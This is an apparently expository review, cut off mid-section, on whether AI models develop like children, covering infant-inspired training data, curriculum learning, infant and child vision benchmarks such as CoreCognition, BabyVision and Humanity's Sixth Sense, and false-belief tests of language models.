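Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BabyVLM-V2*, trained a model to do more than name objects. It has about 1.4 billion parameters, takes in pictures and video, and answers in words. They started with 478 hours of video from three children, recorded when the children were about 6 to 32 months old, and trained the model on the 138 hours in which the speech matched the picture reasonably well.

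Its test has ten tasks based on the NIH Baby Toolbox, a set of assessments for infants and toddlers that a team funded by the US National Institutes of Health released in 2025. In one task the model has to pick which of two pictures shows more things, and in another it has to identify which animals it has already been shown. Wang and colleagues report competitive results overall. The model beat GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024, on the mathematical tasks, which include counting.

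The comparison with GPT-4o is weak evidence about the value of a child's data, because after pretraining the small model, Wang and colleagues trained it on about 113,000 examples of the kinds of task in the test. These examples came from the same children's recordings. A child who takes the Baby Toolbox has not answered thousands of similar questions beforehand. The researchers also used software trained on huge collections of internet images to choose which moments to keep. They have not yet tested children on their version of the tasks, so it is unclear how the model compares with a toddler.

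### Zero-shot world models

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) report the most impressive result with head-camera video in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. They trained a world model, a system that predicts how a scene will change, on 868 hours of video from 34 children, about three months of waking life. "Zero-shot" means that the model performs a task without training on examples of it.

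Each training example is a pair of frames less than half a second apart. The network gets all of the first frame and a tenth of the second frame, in small scattered patches, and has to fill in the rest. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the patches mainly add information about how things have moved. To fill in what's missing, the network has to learn which parts of a scene move together.

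The researchers can then get information from the network by making a small change to its input. To find the edges of a cup, for example, they shift one patch of the cup and treat everything the network predicts will move with that patch as part of the cup.

The network judged which of two points was farther away with more than 90% accuracy, better than GPT-4o. It separated objects from their background about as well as several systems that had learned from images labelled by people, but not as well as the best one. In most cases, it predicted nearly perfectly what happens over a fraction of a second when a hand pushes or lifts something. When Aw and colleagues trained it on just 132 hours from one child, it did about as well on most tasks.

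The training method seems to have made this possible. When the researchers used the same video but hid equal shares of both frames, the results were much worse. Training on more varied video, mostly from the internet, gave similar or somewhat better results, so the child's view had no special advantage. Aw and colleagues conclude that built-in structure helps when data are scarce. They compare their design to an inborn way of learning rather than inborn knowledge of objects. This supports one idea from developmental psychology, but only for vision over very short intervals. The network has no memory for objects that go out of sight and doesn't learn what anything is called.

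### Easy lessons first

Schools teach children addition before algebra. In 1993 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman reported that a neural network also benefited from starting with easy material. He trained it to predict the next word in an artificial language of about two dozen words. Some sentences contained relative clauses, as in "the girls who the dog follows sing". To predict "sing" rather than "sings", the network had to retain the information that the subject was "girls" after processing "dog".

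Elman's network failed when he gave it the full language from the start. It succeeded when he began with simple sentences and gradually mixed in complex ones. It also succeeded on the full language if he wiped its memory after every three or four words at first, then let it remember for longer and longer. Elman suggested that a young child's limited memory may be an advantage, because it restricts her to short patterns she can manage. This might also help explain why children end up better at a new language than adults.

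In 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut tried to reproduce the advantage of starting with simple sentences and couldn't. Their networks generally learned better when trained on the full language from the beginning. Starting with simple sentences did more harm when the language was more natural, with limits on which nouns could go with which verbs. They suspected that Elman's network had failed on the full language because he had set its starting parameters too close to zero, which can stall learning. They also argued that a network doesn't need simplified input, because it learns short, simple patterns before long ones anyway.

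The idea came back in 2009, when Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published *Curriculum Learning*. They trained a network to recognise shapes, beginning with squares, circles and equilateral triangles before adding rectangles, ellipses and other triangles. It made fewer mistakes than a network that saw the harder shapes throughout. A small language model also did slightly better when they started with passages containing only the 5,000 most common words and gradually raised the limit to 20,000. They suggested that easy examples steer early parameter adjustments in a good direction.

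Later experiments mostly failed to find such a benefit in language. Steven Feng, Noah Goodman and Michael Frank trained models in 2024 on conversations ordered from the youngest child to the oldest, in reverse, and at random, and the order made little difference. BabyLM entrants have sorted text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and grammatical complexity, and Bazin and colleagues conclude that none of these orders improved results consistently. In vision, Aw and colleagues trained a version of their network on one child's video in chronological order, and it did about as well as the version without that order.

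Training orders that depend on the model's own progress have done better. Some BabyLM entrants ordered text by how much each piece affected the model's predictions. AMLM-Hard-Decay concentrated on words the model still got wrong. This is closer to a pupil revising her weak subjects than to a parent choosing a simple book. Bazin and colleagues doubt that all such methods are psychologically realistic.

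A model trained to predict the next word can learn something from every passage, however hard. An untrained model given a paragraph from a physics textbook can't learn the physics yet, but it can learn that "the" is common and that a noun often follows it. It can learn more from similar paragraphs later. The model learns simple things first, without anyone sorting the text by difficulty, much as Rohde and Plaut argued.

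### When the learner has to succeed first

In reinforcement learning, the learner tries things and gets a reward when it succeeds. Developers use it to teach language models to solve mathematical problems and write working programs. A learner that never succeeds gets no reward, and so no indication of which attempts were better.

A common method has a model attempt each problem several times, often 16. The program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0, then compares every attempt with the average:

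signal for an attempt = (its reward − average reward) ÷ spread of the rewards

If all 16 attempts fail, or the problem is so easy that they all succeed, every reward equals the average and the program has nothing to adjust. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will produce a useful group of 16 only about once in 600 rounds. If it solves an easier problem 30% of the time, more than 99% of the groups will be useful.

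Starting with easy tasks can also make hard ones learnable. Suppose a robot must make ten correct moves in a row, with four options each time, and gets a reward only at the end. If it guessed, it would succeed about once in a million tries. If the trainer starts it one move from the goal, it needs about four tries. Once it has learned that move, the trainer starts it two moves away, and it needs about four more. If one success is enough to learn each move, the robot learns all ten this way in about 40 tries.

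In 2025, Shubham Parashar and colleagues found benefits of this kind in language models. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, they trained models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on reasoning tasks that got harder over time. These models did better than models that had struggled under ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers also had to phase out the easy tasks, because too much practice on them held the models back.

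*DAPO*, by Qiying Yu and colleagues, chose training problems based on the model's own results. The program skipped any problem on which all 16 attempts had succeeded or all had failed, and drew another. With this addition, the model's score on a set of difficult competition problems rose from 42% to 50%. As the model improved, training shifted towards harder problems, although nobody had sorted them in advance.

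Teachers do something similar when they set work that a pupil can just about manage. The parallel is sound because it rests on a shared cause, as Hesse required of a good analogy: anyone who learns from success has to succeed sometimes. But this also applies to learners other than children. In the 1940s the psychologist B. F. Skinner taught pigeons complicated tricks by rewarding small steps towards them. A model that already solves some of the hard problems should gain less from an easy start, whatever a child of similar ability would need.

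### Curiosity

Infants explore without anyone rewarding them. The MIT article describes an experiment in which 144 babies watched animated animals, some repeatedly, and looked longer at new ones. Researchers can imitate this by rewarding a program whenever something happens that it failed to predict. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues trained a program to play the video game *Super Mario Bros.* with only this kind of reward, not points or progress. It learned to get through more than 30% of the first level. Dying sent it back to a part of the game it could already predict, so it could earn more reward by avoiding enemies.

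Like easy tasks, curiosity helps by giving the learner a signal when success is rare. But if a program that imitates curiosity encounters a television showing random noise, it may watch forever, because it can never predict the next picture. Infants mostly avoid this problem, and tend to look away from things that are too unpredictable as well as from things that are too familiar.

### Why some ideas worked and others did not

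Engineers have gained most from studying childhood when they borrowed a solution to a problem their own system shared. Tasks that gradually get harder and curiosity help a system that rarely succeeds, and built-in assumptions about motion help one that has seen little video. Copying a child's input or its order has brought no consistent benefit. That input suits a child, who starts with a visual system shaped by evolution, pays attention to what people mean, and changes as she grows. A language model has none of these traits when training begins, and transcripts of a child's conversations don't supply them.

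## Tests of object knowledge and vision taken from infants and young children

Babies learn a lot about objects before they can talk, and children talk for years before they can do algebra. If the order claim is right, AI systems should learn in the same sequence, so a model that can do algebra should already be able to keep track of a ball that rolls behind a sofa. Researchers have checked this by adapting the tests that psychologists use on infants and young children.

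### How psychologists measure what infants expect

Infants can't answer questions, so psychologists measure how long they look at things. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through half a circle, like a drawbridge, until the babies lost interest. The researchers then put a box in its path. In some trials the screen rose, hid the box and stopped when it reached the box. In others it swung through the full half circle, including the space where the box had been, because the researchers had secretly removed it. The babies looked longer at this seemingly impossible event, even though they had already lost interest in the full swing.

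In the violation-of-expectation method, the experimenter shows a possible event and an impossible one, and treats longer looking as a sign of surprise. Piaget had concluded that babies start to understand that hidden objects still exist at around eight months, when they begin to search for them. The drawbridge experiment suggested that they understand this months earlier but can't yet organise a search. Results like this are the main evidence for core knowledge. Critics answer that babies may look longer for simpler reasons, for example because a screen that swings further gives them more movement to watch. Baillargeon and others ran control experiments to rule these out, but psychologists still disagree about how much knowledge longer looking implies.

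### Surprise in a video model

Some AI systems learn by predicting parts of a video. Researchers can give them the same kind of test, with prediction error in place of looking time:

surprise = distance between what the model predicted and what the video then showed

The researcher adds up the model's surprise separately for a possible and an impossible version of the same scene. The model passes if the impossible version has the higher total. This is a linking hypothesis, like using surprisal to decide when a model has learned a word. An advantage is that the model doesn't need to understand language.

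Researchers in Paris developed IntPhys, a test that shows each scene in four versions. A screen hides either a ball or an empty spot, then drops to reveal either a ball or an empty spot. The video is possible if the ball is there both times or neither time, and impossible if the ball appears or vanishes behind the screen. Each beginning and each ending occurs in one possible and one impossible video, so a model can pass only by connecting the beginning to the ending, not by spotting a single odd picture.

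In 2022 Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind tested a network called PLATO in a similar way. They trained it on computer-generated videos in which each object was already marked out. PLATO kept a separate record of each object. After the equivalent of 28 hours of video, its prediction error was higher when objects vanished or passed through each other. Similar networks that processed the scene as a whole did much worse. The experiment therefore supported the view that learners innately divide the world into objects but learn from experience how objects behave.

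Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta challenged this in 2025 with V-JEPA, a network that had no such help. The researchers hid parts of ordinary videos, and V-JEPA learned by predicting an abstract summary of each hidden part, as a list of numbers. It identified the impossible video in 98% of IntPhys pairs, and training on about a week of video was enough for it to beat chance. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a system can learn such expectations without built-in core knowledge. But V-JEPA scored only 62% on filmed versions of infant experiments, where guessing gives 50%.

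The same study tested multimodal language models, which accept pictures or video as well as text. They did little better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were possible. These models could write essays but failed a test for infants that V-JEPA, which couldn't read, passed. Each system did well at the kind of task it was trained on, without first going through a stage like infancy.

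Later in 2025, Meta researchers released IntPhys 2, which has more complex and realistic scenes. Most of the models they tested scored near 50%, while people were nearly always right. V-JEPA's success with simple scenes is therefore weak evidence that video models understand objects in general.

### The argument from missing foundations

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, yet nobody could give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. His explanation for this, now called Moravec's paradox, was that seeing and moving have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning evolved only recently. We find seeing easy because our brains are so well adapted to it, so we underestimate how difficult it is. If Moravec is right, the age at which children master a skill is a poor guide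 to how hard it is for a machine.

Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, explain the paradox by development instead. They argue that children build complex abilities on simple ones. For example, a child who understands that spreading out a row of coins doesn't change their number has a basis for learning arithmetic. Language models get larger and take in more data, but they never acquire the simple abilities. Luo and colleagues think this lack of simpler abilities to fall back on also explains why models are brittle, meaning that they may solve a hard problem and then fail when someone changes a small detail.

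They consider three reasons why models might lack core knowledge. Core knowledge may depend on brain structures that humans are born with. Models may have learned it but be unable to retrieve it, because it is spread so thinly over their training data and parameters. Or training on simple and advanced material at the same time may hinder models. The experiments on easy-first training mostly found no benefit for language models, which counts somewhat against the third explanation, although they sorted sentences rather than experiences of objects.

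Luo and colleagues think developers could fix the problem by generating huge numbers of simulated psychology experiments as training data. One candidate is Piaget's three-mountain task, in which a child looks at a model landscape and picks the photograph that shows what a doll would see from the other side. A physics simulator could produce many versions with different mountains and viewpoints.

The weak point of the argument is the step from children to models. Even if a child's arithmetic depends on her understanding of coins, a model's may depend on something else. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and say their explanation holds only if children and models share some basic patterns of development.

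### CoreCognition

*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes CoreCognition, a set of 1,503 multiple-choice questions about pictures and videos that test whether models have simple abilities. The questions cover 12 abilities, which the researchers arranged by Piaget's stages. In one test of object permanence, a video shows a ball disappearing under one of several cups, the cups change places, and the model has to say where the ball is. The researchers tested 230 models with 11 prompts.

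The table shows the percentage of questions that people and two OpenAI models from 2024 answered correctly for some of the abilities. o1, which works through problems step by step before it answers, had the highest overall average.

| Ability | Piaget's stage | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telling where one object ends and another begins | Sensorimotor | 86 | 87 | 79 |
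| Object permanence | Sensorimotor | 88 | 53 | 57 |
| Working out what someone else sees | Concrete operational | 92 | 43 | 55 |
| Intuitive physics | Concrete operational | 92 | 59 | 75 |
| Recognising what someone wants | Formal operational | 82 | 85 | 88 |
| Using tools | Formal operational | 92 | 97 | 98 |

Across all 230 models, scores were lower on abilities that children acquire early than on those they acquire late. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on the late abilities. On seven of the nine abilities from the sensorimotor and concrete operational stages, extra size helped significantly less than on the late ones. Larger models were worse than smaller ones at working out what someone else sees. Models that reason before answering had no clear advantage over similar models that don't. Adding a description of the relevant concept to the prompt raised accuracy by more than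 6%, which fits the idea that models have some of this knowledge but don't always use it.

Li and colleagues then checked whether correct answers came from understanding. They took 45 of the questions and altered each picture so that the same question had the opposite answer. One original picture shows a bridge that looks narrower in the distance only because of perspective. A model that has learned to answer "it's just perspective" will get the original right and the altered version wrong. Many models, including GPT-4o, showed this pattern. Others got the altered pictures right and the originals wrong, as they would if they always answered according to how things look. People did equally well on both sets, but almost no models did, although most beat chance on both.

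CoreCognition is good evidence against the order claim, but it has some weaknesses. The pattern is an average, and seven of the 30 models in the published table of scores show the reverse for two of the abilities. Those seven were much better at working out what someone sees than at recognising what someone wants. The questions about late abilities may also be easier for a system trained on text, because books and websites often explain what a tool is for but rarely mention that a ball is still under its cup. Finally, no infant could take this multiple-choice test. Babies are tested by whether they stare at an impossible event, so a model that fails a question about the event hasn't necessarily failed at what the baby can do.

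The results also give mixed support to the argument about missing foundations. If models' advanced abilities depended on simple ones, models that did well on object permanence should also have done better on the late abilities. Li and colleagues found only weak correlations between them and took this to mean that models lack the supporting structure children have, but it could equally mean that models don't need it. Scores on most of the 12 abilities did predict scores on other public tests of multimodal models, though this may only show that some models are better at nearly everything.

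### BabyVision

*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) compared models directly with children. Its test, BabyVision, has 388 questions of 22 types, based on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of vision. In one question, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the model has to work out which item goes in which bin. Others involve mazes, matching objects to their shadows, or counting the blocks in a pile when some are hidden.

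Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best of the models, answering 49.7% correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%, while 16 adults averaged 94.1%. Gemini counted the blocks correctly 20.5% of the time, compared with 100% for the adults.

Chen and colleagues think that the models lose information by turning pictures into something like a description in words. In the question about the bins, Gemini followed the cup's line down the left side of the picture and along the bottom, but switched to another line at a crossing and ended at the wrong bin. A person can follow the line by eye, which is much easier than describing a curve precisely enough to recognise it again after every crossing.

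The comparison with children used a smaller, 20-question version of the test. Twenty children at each of four ages (three, six, ten and twelve), all from the same school, took it during one class period. Most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 percentage points, or four questions, below the six-year-olds.

Scores seemed to rise only slowly with model size. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family, the version with 4 billion parameters scored 14.6% and the one with 235 billion scored 22.2%. Chen and colleagues suggested that better early vision might require new designs or training methods as well as larger models.

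### When models could write code

Six months later, the scores were much higher. When the Chinese company Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, its announcement listed BabyVision results for five models that were allowed to use the programming language Python (Kimi, 2026). The scores ranged from 81.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, and Kimi K3 scored 85.7%.

A model that can run Python can analyze a picture with code. It can enlarge a corner, measure a distance, or subtract one half of a spot-the-difference puzzle from the other so that only the differences remain. It can solve a maze by writing a program that marks every wall and searches every corridor.

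Moonshot gave no BabyVision scores without Python, so its figures don't show how much of the rise came from the tool and how much from better models. It published scores with and without Python for ZeroBench, a set of very difficult questions about pictures, counting a question as solved if at least one of five attempts was correct. The same five models solved between 17% and 23% of the questions without Python and between 34% and 46% with it. If Python helped as much on BabyVision, a large part of the improvement came from the models' ability to program.

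Whether a model sees a picture or inspects it with code matters when testing vision, though not to someone who only wants to know which bin the apple core goes in. Children use aids too, such as a finger to trace a line, but a child tracing a line still has to see where it goes, while a program that solves a maze does most of what the test was meant to measure. A six-year-old can solve the maze by looking but couldn't write the program. The order claim doesn't allow for models using a skill that people learn late, if at all, to make up for one that people have in early childhood, as these models did.

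The two abilities also have different limits. A program works well on a clean drawing of a maze, but it is harder to write one that can tell whether a toddler is about to fall off a chair. Careful inspection also takes time. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gives results for 161 questions about scientific images, which models could inspect with code and other tools. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 60% and 59%, but Claude used its tools 3.6 times as often per question. Models often inspected an image at length and still got the answer wrong.

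### A larger comparison with children

BabyVision tested 80 children from one school. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) used answers from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany, and gave the same six tasks to 22 multimodal models. The three commercial models were GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The tasks cover vocabulary, understanding sentences, mathematics, other people's beliefs and feelings, visual patterns, and mental rotation.

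The children didn't all answer the same questions, because the software picked easier or harder ones to suit each child. The researchers therefore estimated how able each child was and how difficult each question was. In its simplest form, their method assumes that:

log-odds of a correct answer = the child's ability − the question's difficulty

When a child's ability equals a question's difficulty, she has an even chance of answering correctly. If her ability is one unit higher, her chance is 73%. The full version of the method also allows for lucky guesses. With these estimates of ability and difficulty, Tan and colleagues could work out how the children would have done on every question and compare them with the AI models.

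The models did well on language and mathematics. But all 22 were close to chance on mental rotation, where the child decides which of two shapes is a rotated copy of the original and which is a mirror image. Even the best models struggled with the visual patterns, in which the last of nine squares is missing.

Within the mathematics task, children did better than the models at addition and worse at fractions. The models had most trouble counting objects in a picture. At school, children usually learn to count first, then to add, and later to work with fractions, so the models' results nearly reverse the order in which people learn mathematics.

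Some results do favour the comparison with children. In mathematics, sentence understanding, and beliefs and feelings, the smallest models made mistakes like those of less able children, who were often younger, and the larger models' mistakes were more like those of more able children. On vocabulary and visual patterns, the resemblance depended more on the particular model. Tan and colleagues compared separate models of different sizes and had no checkpoints, so they couldn't see whether any single model's mistakes changed in this way during training.

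They had also reduced all the pictures to 512 by 512 pixels, which may have removed some detail. Other researchers have trained specialised vision networks to do mental rotation well, so not all neural networks are poor at it.

### Seeing what a picture implies

In October 2026 Scale AI, which produces training data and tests for AI developers, and the AI company Elorian published a test of things adults understand at a glance (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's Sixth Sense*). The questions include whether a car would fit between two parked ones and why someone had stopped running after a bus. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions about photographs and videos, and reviewers kept 522. The reviewers rejected questions that needed expert knowledge and questions that anyone could answer by enlarging part of the picture. Excluding the second kind made the test harder for a model that relies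 on Python.

Twenty people answered 93.1% of the questions correctly, and the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6%. When the researchers removed the pictures, the model's score fell to 6.6%, so it was not simply guessing from the wording. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has since taken first place on Scale Labs, the company's public leaderboard, with 55.4%, but its lead is well within the margin of error.

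Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) shows some of the questions. One pairs a photograph of library shelves full of law journals with the question of whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the gaps between the books. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each tried three times and answered every time that there was too little space.

Four of the models with high BabyVision scores also took this test:

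| Model | BabyVision, with Python | Humanity's Sixth Sense, without tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9% | 30.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7% | 25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% | 23.5% |
| People | 94.1% | 93.1% |

Adults found the two tests about equally easy. Claude Fable 5 scored nearly as well as adults on BabyVision but far below them on the other test, so its BabyVision score alone would have been a poor basis for predicting how it would do on the other.

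Part of the difference comes from the tools. Guo and colleagues repeated 388 of the questions with models running inside Claude Code and Codex, programs that let a model work in many steps and inspect the images. Claude Opus 5 rose from 30.8% to 51.3%, and typically took 72 steps to answer a question that a person answers at a glance. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 59.3%. With tools, the models missed fewer clues and misidentified fewer objects. But enlarging a photograph doesn't add any information about depth, and the models mistook things that overlap in a flat picture for things that line up in space about as often as before (102 errors without tools and 101 with them).

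Guo and colleagues also sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. About 53% came from misjudging something visible, such as a size or the direction someone was facing, and 41% from failing to infer something the picture implied. Only about 5% were errors of logic. Like the other tests, these results place the main weakness in vision.

Scores on this test are rising as well. Claude Opus 4.8 got 23.5%, Opus 5 got 30.5% and Opus 5.5 got 44.6%, all without tools. The people tested for comparison were adults, so the test can't show what age of child these models resemble.

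### Advanced abilities without the early ones

The most likely reason for the reversed order is how the models were trained. The internet is full of algebra, computer code and legal argument, but people seldom write down what everyone can see. Developers also train models by rewarding correct solutions in mathematics and programming, because computers can check these automatically. Infants, by contrast, spend months looking at and handling things before they understand a word. If this explanation is right, a model gains an ability when its training supports it, regardless of when children acquire it.

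In January 2026, models with worse eyesight than a six-year-old were already strong at advanced mathematics, and models have since gone much further. A forecaster who believed the order claim at the time could have wrongly concluded from this poor eyesight that the models were nowhere near expert work. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such simple failures with AI's recent achievements, including computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about how fluids flow.

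Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2% on BabyVision in January, and by July its successor, Opus 4.8, scored 81.2% when it could write Python code. So she would also have been wrong to assume that a model that scored like a three-year-old would take years to improve, as a child does.

Some elementary failures remain, but they have become less frequent and harder to predict. Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, collected 544 very easy questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They built the questions in groups of four similar ones, each starting from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in May or June 2026. By November the five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly at the first attempt. When a model had to be right on every repeat and every version of a question, the average fell to 85.8%. Across the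 18 models tested, 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception questions, where more time to reason helped much less than it did with text.

A child who correctly counts the mugs in one picture can usually manage the next picture too, but a model may succeed on one picture and fail on a nearly identical one. One success is therefore weak evidence that the model no longer makes that kind of mistake.

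## Giving a model a mental age from psychological tests

In 1908 the French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon sorted a set of questions and puzzles by the age at which most children could do them. A child who got as far as those for eight-year-olds had a mental age of eight, whatever her real age. Schools found the number useful because it gave them some idea of what else she could do. When researchers report that a language model performs like a six-year-old, readers may similarly conclude that it has a six-year-old's other abilities. The best-known evidence for this mental-age claim comes from a test of whether children understand that someone can be wrong.

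### The false-belief test

In one test for children, a character called Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The experimenter then asks where Sally will look for it when she comes back. Most three-year-olds say the box, where the marble is. By about five, most say the basket. They can now keep what they know apart from what Sally knows, which is part of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, know and want. In another version, the experimenter shows a child that a crayon box has sweets in it, then asks what someone who hasn't looked inside will expect to find.

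A child's answer is informative because it tends to go with other abilities and experiences. Kosinski (2023) notes in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* that children who do well on such tests tend to have better language, take part in family conversations, and know words for mental states, such as "think". At around the same age, they also get better at keeping secrets and telling convincing lies. A parent whose daughter says "the basket" can reasonably expect her to be better at hide-and-seek.

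### Level with six-year-olds

Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, gave false-belief stories to eleven language models. The classic stories were probably in the models' training data, so an assistant who didn't know what he hoped to find wrote 40 new ones, 20 each of two kinds. In one, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and Sam reads the label without looking inside. The model had to complete one sentence about what Sam would see if she opened the bag and another about what she tells a friend she has found.

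A model could get the second answer right by assuming that people in stories are always mistaken. Kosinski therefore gave each task three control stories in which the character knows the truth, for example because Sam looks in the bag first. He also wrote a reversed version of each of the four stories, with the popcorn and the chocolate swapped. A model solved a task only if it got all 16 answers right, two for each of the eight stories.

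GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, including 90% of those about containers and 60% of those about moved objects. In a 2024 *PNAS* paper, Kosinski compared this with the results of 178 studies of children and concluded that GPT-4 performed as well as six-year-olds. GPT-3.5-turbo and the slightly older davinci-003 each solved 20%, less than the average three-year-old.

The ages depend heavily on how the tests are designed and scored. Kosinski acknowledged that his scoring rule was stricter than the usual ones for children. Under his rule, a model that answered 98% of questions correctly, with its mistakes falling at random, would solve only about 72% of the tasks. According to Ullman, a critic of the study, the first version of Kosinski's *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* put the best model then available on a par with nine-year-olds. The March 2023 version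 gave davinci-003 a score of 90% and an age of seven. Its score fell to 60% when he revised the stories and to 20% when he added the controls. These changes lowered the same model's mental age from seven to under three.

### Small changes to the stories

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard University, wrote eight slightly altered versions of two of Kosinski's stories, all of which should have been easy for anyone who understands beliefs. One of the original stories was the one about the popcorn. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) reports that davinci-003 got all eight versions wrong. The table gives five of them.

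| Change to the story | Model's answer | Probability it gave that answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam can't read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam the truth, and she believes him | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
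| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is in the basket | 99% |

The wording of the question also affected the model's answers. When the model had to complete a sentence about what Sam loves eating, it favoured popcorn for the transparent bag, but it switched to chocolate when the story contained an accidental extra space.

Ullman argued that one failure can tell us more than many successes. If a machine answers a hundred problems like 3 × 7 correctly but can't do 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the answers to the easy ones, and it would be silly to say it is 99% of the way to being able to multiply.

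Kosinski replied that Ullman had chosen only two of the 40 tasks, and that a model can fail for reasons unrelated to reasoning about minds. Davinci-003 might not have understood transparency, just as poor children once got an intelligence-test question wrong because they didn't know what a regatta was. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) altered the transparent-bag story step by step and found some support for this explanation. Models often failed to infer that a person who sees a transparent container knows what is in it.

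Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, suggest another reason. A child who watches puppets act out a story can ignore the label on the bag, but a reader assumes that the writer mentioned it because it matters, and developers train models to pick up on such hints. Hu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people did worse on the altered stories than on the originals, although the models did even worse than the people.

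These explanations account for the failure with the transparent bag better than the one with the cat, because working out that Mark knows where he put the cat requires no knowledge of plastic. But the reason for the failures hardly matters to the mental-age claim. A six-year-old who passes the standard test also knows that people can see through a clear bag, and this model either lacked that knowledge or didn't use it. Its score on the standard stories was a poor guide to its performance even on very similar ones.

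### Newer models

Ullman expected later models to pass his versions of the stories, partly because the published stories could end up in training data. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, therefore wrote a new story for each of his changes. They gave these stories to models that reason step by step before answering, including GPT-5, Claude and Grok 4. The reasoning models coped better with such changes than models that answered directly. De Haan and colleagues think the reasoning models had become more reliable at finding the right answer and had not acquired a new way of thinking about minds.

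In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to create beliefs as well as recognise them. A model might have to make Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she is somewhere else. It could move objects and send people in and out of rooms, but couldn't tell them anything. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than the 40 adults tested. The adults' results varied less with the setting, such as a hotel or a military base.

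In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), Sohail, Zhong and colleagues had models and adults play two games that reward anticipating an opponent. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, the opponents were programs built to reason zero, one or two steps ahead. GPT-5 adapted to each program and did better than people. In the other game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while the employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did in that game.

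A forecaster who took GPT-4's mental age literally in 2023 might have expected it to be several years before a model could outwit adults. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a little over two years after GPT-4.

### What a model learns first

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) examines how the ability to pass false-belief tests appears during training, using checkpoints from two families of open models. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the OLMo 2 models on 4 to 5 trillion. In a typical story, David puts some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he is out or while he watches. The researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to "garage" and "fridge" as the next word after "David thinks the wine is in the"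 or "David goes to get the wine from the".

Neither model size nor the amount of training data was enough alone. Even the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model stayed near chance, and so did the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, although it was trained on more than ten times as much data. Only the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models improved, and only late in pretraining, when they had processed far more language than a person does in a lifetime.

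The largest OLMo 2 model generally learned to report where the wine was at the start and end of the story before it learned to report where David would look for it. This fits the order claim, since we would expect a child to follow the facts of a story before the characters' mistakes about them. But the task itself may explain the order, because no learner could work out David's outdated belief without keeping track of where the wine had been.

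Other results don't fit a comparison with children. David had put the wine in the garage and Marta had moved it to the fridge, but the model favoured Marta when asked who had put it in the garage, and favoured the garage when asked where Marta "thinks" it is. The word "thinks" seems to have made the model favour the old location whatever the character knew. Late in pretraining, the model suddenly got better at predicting where a mistaken David would go, but worse at saying what he "thinks" when he had watched Marta move the wine. Post-training helped it predict where a mistaken David would go but didn't remove the effect of "thinks".

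A child can't understand why David looks in the garage without knowing that he left the wine there. The model often gave the right answer about David's belief even when it couldn't say who had put the wine there.

### One model, several ages

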